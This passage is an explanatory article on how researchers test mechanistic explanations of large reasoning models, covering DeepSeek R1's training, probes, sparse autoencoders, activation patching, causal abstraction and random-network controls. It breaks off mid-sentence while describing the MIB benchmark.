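# Interpreting large reasoning models: how explanations are tested and what theory exists

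## Reasoning models and the claims made about their insides

A large reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace or chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were early examples.

There is now little doubt that large reasoning models can solve hard problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how a team at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, how such models then reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and how in May 2026 one of OpenAI's models solved a famous open problem in a single attempt. It is much less clear what happens inside them. The reasoning trace is itself an output of the network, though it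 looks like an explanation because it sets out readable steps that end in the answer. The network could in principle produce a plausible derivation and a correct answer by a process that resembles neither. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what the process is by studying the internal computation as well as the text.

### How a transformer produces one token

Nearly all reasoning models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again. Each run, called a forward pass, yields one token.

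During a pass, every token position carries a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. It starts as an embedding, which stands for the token itself, and then goes up through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a plain sum, which in simplified notation is:

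h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the embedding, a_k is what the attention part of layer k added, and m_k is what the other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), added. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay as training set them.

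Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head compares a "query" from the current position with "keys" from that position and earlier ones, then copies over a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, and Barez and colleagues also credit it with much of the recall of facts. Because each component only adds to the stream, a researcher can remove one contribution and see what changes. The drawback is that the stream is crowded. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) likens it to a public highway that carries many millions of channels between components.

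### Two places of computation

Our example is a small problem: a shop sells 36 red pens and 59 blue pens at 4 euros each, so how much money does it take in? The answer is 380 euros. For simplicity, we assume that each number is a single token.

A model that answers immediately has to compute (36 + 59) × 4 = 380 in one forward pass, and none of the intermediate steps appear in its output. Attention has to bring 36 and 59 together, some layers have to add them, and enough layers have to remain after that to multiply the sum by 4. One way to do the addition is to split it up: one group of components might estimate the sum's size (somewhere in the nineties) while another works out from 6 and 9 that the last digit is 5.

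A reasoning model writes "36 + 59 = 95" and then "95 × 4 = 380". Each token still takes a full pass through the model, with hidden work of the kind just described. But once 95 is in the text, later passes receive it as input at the bottom layer and can use all the layers for the multiplication.

Attention lets later positions read the activations of earlier ones, so a result can carry forward without being written down, but only to higher layers. If a result first appears at layer 20, only layer 21 and the layers above it can use it, at that position or any later one. The model must write the result as a token before lower layers can use it. A forward pass therefore has a fixed number of sequential steps, and a longer trace adds more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites consistent evidence that reasoning models use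 about as much of their depth as the models they were trained from. This suggests that the gains come from longer contexts rather than deeper computation per token.

So anyone explaining a reasoning model has to specify whether they mean the computation within a pass or the text carried between passes. If the shop's model answers 376, the pass that produced the sum may have made the error, or it may have added correctly using a number that an earlier pass miscopied into the text. The trace can also contain a wrong sum when the model gives the correct answer, 380, because a later pass worked from the original numbers. Trace faithfulness is the extent to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

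### How developers make a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and each update makes outputs like those that scored well more likely. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

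DeepSeek's R1 is the standard documented example of a reasoning model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls R1's training recipe the clearest on record, and the weights are public. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models built on this base.

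For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT altogether. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and simple rules rewarded a correct answer and the use of tags around the reasoning. The training algorithm then scored each output against its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose all 16 outputs have the tags right and 4 have the answer right. Those 4 then score about +1.7 each, and the other 12 about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew much longer, although nobody had asked for length. They were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

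R1 itself was the attempt to fix that, in four stages:

1. SFT on a "cold start" set of long traces in a readable, conversational style. AIME accuracy after this stage was only 59.0%.
2. RLVR, with an extra reward for keeping to one language (74.0%).
3. A second round of SFT on roughly 800,000 samples. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) breaks these down into 600,000 reasoning samples, which DeepSeek had filtered for correct answers, and 200,000 of other kinds (78.1%).
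4. A last round of reinforcement learning that added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness (79.8%).

DeepSeek then distilled several smaller models from the result.

R1-Zero's rewards depended on the answer and the tags, not on the reasoning itself. R1's language reward did act on the reasoning text, but only on how it looked, and DeepSeek found that it slightly lowered performance. In the last stage, the harmlessness model judged the trace along with the answer, which put pressure on what the trace contained. None of these rewards required the trace to be an accurate record of how the network got its answer.

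The record of R1's training is also incomplete. DeepSeek says the cold-start set had "thousands" of examples, and the textbook says more than 100,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, notes that the set's exact composition is unknown. DeepSeek adds that the pretraining data included a good deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. It is therefore not obvious which stage of training leads R1 to write "wait" and go back over a step, and controlled training experiments are needed to separate the effects of each stage.

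### The basic tools

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a model's activations. In the pens example, a researcher would record activations from thousands of additions and train the probe to predict the last digit of each sum. High accuracy on new problems means that the digit can be read from the activations.

Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so an SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by looking at the text on which it is active.

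The remaining methods change the computation. A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations during a pass to push behaviour one way, such as towards more checking of earlier steps. *Activation patching* takes activations from one run and puts them into another. For example, a researcher might run the model on 36 + 59 and on 36 + 52, copy the activations at one layer and position from the second run into the first, and see whether the first run's answer moves from 95 towards 88. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to test whether the behaviour persists.

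Many of these experiments aim to find a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two uses of the word. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across a whole dataset, while others trace how features interact on one prompt. A result of the second kind may hold only for that prompt.

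### Three strengths of claim

Most disputes about these tools are over how much a result shows. It may show that some information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, or that a given process is how the model does the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability papers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports.

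If a probe decodes the final 5 of 95 at layer 20 almost without error, the information is present at that layer. But it may be a by-product that no later component uses, or something upstream may drive both the activations and the answer. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal, which is when a model declines a harmful request. A good probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it.

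Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention. If patching in the activations for a final digit of 8 changes the answer to 98, the model uses that information, at least on the prompts tested and for that kind of edit. This is stronger evidence of use than a probe provides. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

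The claim about how the model does the task requires much more evidence. Researchers have to trace the route from input to output and rule out other routes that fit the same data. The patching result does not show where the 9 of 95 comes from or whether a second pathway could supply the 5. Researchers call the question of whether the evidence fits only one explanation identifiability. According to Joshi and colleagues, an ablation that disrupts a behaviour shows that the ablation has an effect, but does not yet show that the mechanism has a unique location.

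*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network more practically, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. If the model combines a rough size with an exact last digit, it should make particular mistakes when its estimate of size is off, such as answering 85 or 105 instead of 95. An explanation that predicts such errors before anyone has looked for them deserves more trust than one that only fits the examples it came from. The formal measures of a good explanation build on the same idea.

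All of this also applies to the written trace. The trace states that "36 + 59 = 95", but to find out whether the later passes used that sum, we have to change the 95 and see what happens to the 380.

### What the field lacks

Hu and colleagues posted their survey in January 2026 and presented it in July at ACL, a leading language processing research conference. They reviewed work on how reasoning models train, reason and fail, and concluded that researchers had not yet fully moved from describing these models to understanding them systematically. They name three gaps.

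One goal is to use findings about internals to improve training and deployment. So far there are only early cases, such as using attention patterns to decide which parts of a trace deserve reward. A second goal is to develop better methods that can handle the size of these models and give results that hold for more than one network. The last is a predictive theory. Hu and colleagues have in mind something like the scaling laws of pretraining, which are used to predict a model's performance from its size and data. They complain that the field instead has a collection of local explanations, each for one model or one dataset.

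These gaps are connected. A theory that predicted how a model would fail would be immediately useful, and it would also give researchers a way to test the explanations their methods produce. Practical success is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct, because a steering vector can make a model better at arithmetic even if the explanation of why it works is false. Barez and colleagues also warn that correctly identifying a mechanism and testing it causally does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

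### Why reasoning models are harder to study

The most obvious difficulty is length. In its later training steps, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens for one problem. *Trace as State* (2026) fed traces from newer models back to them as input, and several were so long that it cut each one off at 50,000 characters, or about eight thousand words. In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built software to sort such traces into levels because the steps that matter are hard to find among routine text. Length is a bigger problem for internal explanations because, as Barez and colleagues point out, most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of one token. A trace of ten thousand tokens involves ten thousand such choices, and explaining each of them, even if it were feasible, would still not explain why the model took up one plan and dropped another. A second run on the same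 problem may also go completely differently, because the software draws tokens at random.

The clean way to learn what a training stage does is to repeat the training with that stage changed, but few groups can afford to do this at the scale of R1. Hu and colleagues say that SAEs also become prohibitively expensive to train on the largest models. Researchers therefore often study small distilled models instead, which DeepSeek released partly for this purpose. R1's distilled models learned by imitating its outputs and never went through the reinforcement learning that shaped R1, so findings about their insides may not hold for R1.

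That is one instance of a wider problem. Hu and colleagues note that findings often fail to carry over to another architecture, or even to another training run. For example, finding a direction that controls backtracking in one network does not show that other networks have a counterpart.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models, so outsiders can prompt those models and read their outputs but cannot record or patch their activations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of software for the company's own method of tracing computation through a network. The software runs on popular open-weight models, so other groups can test the method, but they cannot test what Anthropic reports about the inside of Claude.

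## What a mechanistic claim must show

A researcher who thinks they have found an addition circuit can test it in many ways, and the field has not agreed on which tests count. Barez and colleagues complain that SAE researchers report how well they reconstruct activations, circuit researchers report how much of a behaviour the circuit preserves, and steering-vector researchers report how much the behaviour changes. These numbers are hard to compare, even when all three methods serve the same purpose. Researchers also tend to pick favourable examples and leave out simple baselines such as random directions. Barez and colleagues therefore propose testing every method on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

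Most of their measures start from one quantity. Let S be the set of components under study, x a prompt, and M a score for the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of the right answer. The intervention effect is the change in score when the researcher replaces the activations of S, by ablation or patching:

s(S, x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

The average over prompts that call for a behaviour B is s(S, B).

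### The five dimensions

*Attribution faithfulness* is how well a method's importance scores match measured intervention effects. It is unrelated to trace faithfulness. The scores can differ from the measured effects because many methods never run the interventions. A large network has too many connections to test one by one, so edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. It assumes that each effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only approximately true in a nonlinear network. Barez and colleagues check such scores by their correlation with the measured effects and by the average size of the error. Both checks are needed because a method could rank every component correctly and still overstate every effect tenfold.

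*Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for. One measure is the share of prompts on which replacing S changes the score by more than a chosen threshold. For methods that rebuild activations, such as SAEs, a researcher can put the rebuilt activations into the network and measure how much of the performance lost by ablating the layer they restore. If the network's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with the layer ablated and 2.4 with the rebuilt activations, the method has reversed (6.0 − 2.4) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 90% of the increase in loss.

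*Stability* is whether the finding survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased prompt. *Human interpretability* is whether the explanation helps people. To measure it, Barez and colleagues propose showing people an explanation and asking them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The score is their accuracy minus that of people who had no explanation. Barez and colleagues worry that the field rewards explanations that persuade readers over those that match the network.

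The remaining dimension, *causal validity*, is the one that most disputes are about. It has three parts:

Necessity(S) = 1 − (average score with S ablated) / (average normal score)

Sufficiency(S) = (average score with everything except S ablated) / (average normal score)

Specificity(S) = |s(S, B)| / (sum of |s(S, B′)| over B and a set of control behaviours)

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on two-digit addition. It scores 0.20 when a researcher ablates a set of components, and 0.60 when only that set is active. The set's necessity is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75, and its sufficiency is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

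Removing any large piece of a network does some damage, so Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random sets of the same size as well. Suppose the random sets leave a score of 0.70, which gives a necessity of 1 − 0.70/0.80 = 0.125. Then most of the circuit's necessity of 0.75 comes from which components the researcher chose, and little from how many. If the random sets had also left 0.20, the 0.75 would be no evidence for the circuit.

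Specificity is the share of an ablation's total damage that falls on the target task, and it guards against mistaking a general-purpose set for one specific to addition. The ablation lowers addition by 0.60. If it also lowers subtraction by 0.10 and the recall of capital cities by 0.05, specificity is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. If it lowers all three by 0.60, specificity is only a third, and the set probably does something that every task needs, such as keeping the text coherent.

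The ratios also depend on what a broken model would score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing still scores 0.25, so necessity cannot rise much above 1 − 0.25/0.80 = 0.69 even if the ablation destroys the ability completely. This is another reason to compare results with random sets rather than an ideal of 1. Even without this limit, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

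### When two parts do the same job

Necessity can also fail in the other direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

When the input is 1, the right output is also 1. If either A or B is ablated by setting it to 0, the other still produces the right output, but ablating both destroys the behaviour. Each component therefore has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Someone who tested the components one at a time and looked only at necessity would conclude that neither takes part.

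A behaviour is overdetermined when several pathways, each sufficient by itself, produce it. This happens in language models, where other components can compensate for an ablated one. A low necessity score for a single component is therefore weak evidence that the component does not contribute to the behaviour. Researchers can ablate components jointly, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs, and the redundancy may involve more than two components.

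### Explanations as fitted models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The paper lists similar failures in interpretability, including methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, and argues that better corrections will fix only some of them.

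In the paper's account, an explanation is a simpler model that a researcher fits to a network in order to answer a chosen set of causal queries. A query might be "what does the network output here?" or "what would it output if this activation were zero?" To set up the problem, the researcher has to choose which queries matter and how much, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

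L(e) = average over queries q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

Familiar methods fit this framework. In linear probing, the admissible explanations are linear maps and the error is the misclassification rate. In circuit discovery, the admissible explanations are parts of the network, and the queries concern what happens when the rest is ablated.

The paper separates four ways for this to go wrong. *Estimation error* comes from limited data, which can produce results that change with the random seed or pass a test by luck, as with the salmon. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation the researcher allows fits badly. For example, if a network arranged the ten digits around a circle, a researcher who allowed only a single direction would never describe them well, and the large remaining error would reveal the problem. *Non-identifiability* means that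 several incompatible explanations fit equally well. A *mismatch between the measure and the claim* occurs when, for example, someone treats a probe's accuracy as proof that the network uses the information the probe detects.

More data and proper corrections reduce estimation error, and comparisons with suitable null models detect much of the mismatch. Non-identifiability is harder to resolve, because more data of the same kind will not distinguish between the competing explanations. The paper traces it to two sources. Underspecification mainly affects probes, SAEs and other methods that predict without intervening. The class of explanations is so flexible that many of them fit the same observations, and researchers can reduce the problem by restricting the class, for instance to simpler probes. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, because the network contains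 several pathways that are each sufficient for the behavior. Researchers need to address it by testing the network in more ways.

In the system with two copies, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have zero error if the only query is whether a circuit by itself reproduces the normal output. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which no sensible rule can break because the system is symmetric. A second query tests what happens when we force A to 1 while the input is 0. The real system outputs 1, but {B} predicts 0 because it leaves A out. The mirror-image query, which forces B to 1, eliminates {A} and leaves only {A, B}, the right answer that the preference for small circuits had ruled out.

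If at least one explanation fits perfectly, extra queries can rule out tied explanations but cannot add new ones. Until a query breaks the tie, researchers should report every tied explanation, for example by saying that either pathway suffices. Such a query can be hard to find in a large network, because a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts and nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose it.

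The paper argues that identifiability matters most to someone who believes that a network runs a particular algorithm, whatever we can prove about it, and that the job is to find that algorithm. Their evidence has to distinguish the true algorithm from its rivals. This seems right. The statistical view has a narrower scope than the argument might suggest, though, because the paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, studies of what human users understand, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs.

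Published papers seldom state the assumptions that would make their conclusions unique. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that "validation is not identification", meaning that a high score shows what changed under an intervention, but a further argument must show why that change picks out one mechanism. Activation patching, for example, supports a claim about a circuit only if the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, the patch does not activate dormant ones, and the score captures the behaviour in question. They audited ten well-known papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support outright, three did so in part, and the other two were critiques of existing methods. The sample was hand-picked and had a single coder, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. A follow-up on 30 papers used two coders, but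 they read only titles and abstracts, where few researchers would list assumptions.

### Causal abstraction

Some researchers want to show that a network carries out a specific algorithm, not only that certain components matter. The leading theory of what this means is causal abstraction, which holds that an algorithm describes a network correctly if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers this theory as a common language for the field and a guard against "just-so" stories.

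To add 36 + 59 in the pens problem, the school method adds the units (6 + 9 = 15), writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The hypothesis is that the network has an internal variable for the carry. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 36 + 59 (the base) and on 18 + 11 (the source), which has no carry. In the base run, they then replace the activity of the part of the network thought to hold the carry with its activity from the source run. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. In the algorithm, changing the carry from 1 to 0 changes the answer from 95 to 85, so the network passes the test on this pair if it also answers 85. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

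The difficulty is to find what holds the carry. In the strictest version of the theory, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own separate group of neurons. Networks rarely keep their variables apart so neatly. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function φ, the alignment map, which re-expresses the activation vector h in new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert back:

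h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

Distributed alignment search finds φ by training. It adjusts the map until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's, usually allowing only rotations of the activation space. This restriction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along straight directions or in flat subspaces. A weakness of the method is that it trains φ to produce the same agreement that would confirm that the network implements the algorithm.

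### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how serious this weakness can be. They proved that if φ can be any invertible function at all, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No layer loses information, so that different inputs always give different activations.
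3. At every layer, some activation vector exists for each possible output that would make the network produce it.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Conditions 2 and 3 matter most. The activations contain everything about the input, and for any answer, some vector produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the relevant information from the swapped coordinates, compute the algorithm's answer, and pass the later layers a vector that produces it. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

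The conditions are fairly mild. The paper shows that condition 2 holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Condition 3 can fail in theory, because the final layer may be too narrow to make every token the top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

The experiments show that researchers can train such maps in some cases. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, rotations gave much lower accuracy at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. A flexible nonlinear map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every layer, so this apparent finding depended on the kind of map used. The researchers also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. They could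 align a simple algorithm even with small models that cannot do the task, and with untrained ones. But one algorithm for the matching task stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map they trained, so training may fail to find a map that exists in principle.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem. They compare it to an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. They also accept that the network implements the algorithm under such a map, since the map gives precise control over the network's output, but they deny that every true claim of this sort is a good explanation. Like Sharkey and colleagues, they want an explanation to predict what the network will do on new inputs. They cite a test in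 which a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables that researchers had located with linear maps helped predict whether the model would still be right when the prompt changed, for instance to another currency.

The flexible maps do badly by this standard, at least in one case. Sutter's team trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. They too conclude that generalisation should play a central part. So the two sides mostly agree on what to do, but they still disagree about what "implements" should mean.

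Another natural response is to allow only linear maps, and the 2025 paper says that the problem does not arise in the same way for them. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason. This requires only one direction that separates the inputs by some property and an unrelated direction that changes the output. A linear map can combine the two directions, so that swapping the property changes the output even though the network never connects them.

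English verbs agree with their subjects in number, not gender. In their clearest example, which is deliberately absurd, the team trained a map under which changing the subject from "man" to "woman" made a Pythia model favour "are" over "is". The map was a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear change to just two coordinates, and it worked on held-out sentences. Plain rotations had a weaker effect. The paper proves that they can also give misleading results, but under stricter conditions.

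The same kind of map also found a more plausible feature, a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, with high interchange accuracy. Ablating the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating two random dimensions left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The supposed carry was enough to control the answer, but the model could add almost perfectly without it. The layout of the activations also looked wrong. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the two lined up in a genuine agreement feature.

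The ablation is not quite decisive because, as the paper acknowledges, other components might have made up for the loss. As with A and B, a high interchange score can come from a parasite and a low necessity score can come from a backup, so each test is weak alone. Here the geometry adds independent evidence, which makes the parasite the better explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that even when an algorithm and a network respond identically to matching interventions, this agreement does not establish where in the network each variable is located.

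### What changes when the model writes a long trace

Researchers developed most of these tests on prompts with one-token answers. The same formulas apply to reasoning models, but researchers must make several decisions that they couldn't get wrong with a short prompt.

The score M could measure the probability of the next token after a fixed stretch of trace, the chance that the model goes back over a step in the next paragraph, or the chance that the final answer is right. A component can be necessary for one of these and irrelevant to another. Interchange interventions are also harder to define on long traces. With two short sums, a researcher can swap activations at the same position. In two long traces, the carry might come up at token 212 in one and at token 540 in the other, or one trace might use a method that never carries. The researcher then has to decide which moments correspond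 before swapping activations, and that decision is part of the hypothesis.

Sampling noise makes the score an estimate even for a single problem. In the earlier example, the normal score was 0.80 and random ablations left 0.70. With 100 independent attempts in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so a gap of 0.10 could easily be chance. With 1,000 attempts it is about 0.02, and the gap is clear. Repeated attempts at the same ten problems are not independent evidence about addition in general, however many there are. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness but doesn't help much, because it tests only one path, and changing one early token can change the rest of the trace.

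An intervention is harder to interpret when it changes the text that the model later reads. Suppose a model is solving (36 + 59) × 4, and a researcher ablates a component just before the model writes the sum. The model writes 94 instead of 95, then correctly multiplies 94 by 4 to get 376. The wrong final answer makes the component look necessary for the whole problem, though it may have no role in the multiplication. To check whether the error came through the written number, the researcher can keep the ablation but put 95 back into the text. If the model now answers 380, it did. If the answer is still wrong, some of the effect came through activations that later positions read directly.

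Conversely, the model may write 94, check its work, correct the mistake and finish with 380. The component then has zero necessity for the final answer, even if it performed the original addition. This is overdetermination across time, which a standard ablation at one position will miss. Ablating the component throughout the trace might also disable the check, but it might disrupt many unrelated steps too. A claim of necessity in a reasoning model therefore means little unless it specifies where in the trace the ablation was applied and whether the later text could change.

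Rewritten text also makes it harder to apply the statistical view of explanation, which assumes a fixed distribution of inputs. When a model reads its own output, an intervention on one pass changes the inputs to all later passes. Researchers can restore the assumption by treating the whole generation as one system whose inputs are the prompt and the random draws. But that system has thousands of passes and many more pathways that could substitute for one another.

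Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework takes a lot of compute. Running 100 problems with ten traces each, at 10,000 tokens a trace, takes 10 million tokens. Testing whether a single set of components is necessary would require a normal run, one ablation and 20 random controls, or 220 million tokens in total. They also acknowledge that other formulas might work as well as theirs, that cut-offs for success have little theoretical basis, and that studies with human subjects are slow and subjective. They warn that results depend on the task, so a method that does well on factual recall may do poorly on reasoning.

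## Tests on networks whose workings are known

All these tests are weakened by the lack of a correct description of a large language model to check an explanation against. Researchers therefore also try their methods on networks whose workings they know at least in part. For example, they use networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, or networks in which they have planted a mechanism or a behaviour.

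### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some directions in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicted the label better than chance.

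The correlations are easy to dismiss because the researchers deliberately repeated the salmon study's mistake of not correcting for the number of tests. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so the activations still depend on whether a review contains a word like "awful". A probe can detect that dependence even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

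The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. A researcher trains the same probe on B copies of the network, each with fresh random weights, and computes:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none of them matches the trained network. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08.

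The test eliminated one standard finding and weakened two others. On 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they had beaten a simple baseline. The third probe used the representations of place names in Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The random copies of this model kept the trained embeddings, which by themselves explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers lowered that to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end they scored about 25 standard deviations higher, so this network adds something to what its embeddings contain.

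A layer that fails the test may still hold the information, because the test measures only what the trained layers add. Parts of speech, for example, are largely readable from the words themselves.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One language model then wrote a description of each of 100 sampled features. To score a description, they showed a language model passages with certain words marked and asked whether the marks matched the feature.

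In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Replacing every word's embedding with fresh noise at each occurrence lowered the score almost to chance, so the score was not meaningless. In the smallest models, the trained network also scored higher than the random one. But a good average score on a large model evidently does not show that the SAE has found anything the model learned.

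Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random networks, in how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, at every depth. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to more tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract than a word. Random networks probably score so well because a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe correctly.

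### Too many right answers

Random controls expose explanations of mechanisms that do not exist, but they are less useful when a network has a mechanism that several descriptions fit. To find out how common this is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) used networks small enough to try nearly every candidate explanation.

In one study, researchers examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first looked for circuits that gave the right output by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 placements with perfect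 interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect placement of an algorithm. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in a similar network, and many differ only in what a gate would do with input combinations that never reach it. Ignoring those differences leaves six readings, which still differ on what individual neurons compute.

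Larger networks had more explanations, but networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer, up to about four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model is very large and also computes many things at once, so it is unclear how many explanations it would have. The only larger test used an image classifier for the digits 0 and 1, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

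### Planted circuits and shared benchmarks

Researchers who build a network's mechanism themselves can check whether an explanation of it is correct. The cleanest way to build one is to write an algorithm as a program and compile it into a transformer's weights, using a compiler such as DeepMind's Tracr. But compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary trained model. A compromise is to train a network as usual but force its components to follow a chosen circuit.

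*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that includes one network whose workings are known. Most of it uses ordinary models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and short tasks: naming the recipient of a gift, two-digit arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It has a private test set, so researchers cannot tune a method to the answers.

MIB's first track is for methods that find circuits. Let m be the gap between the network's scores for the right answer and for the answer to a contrasting prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is then:

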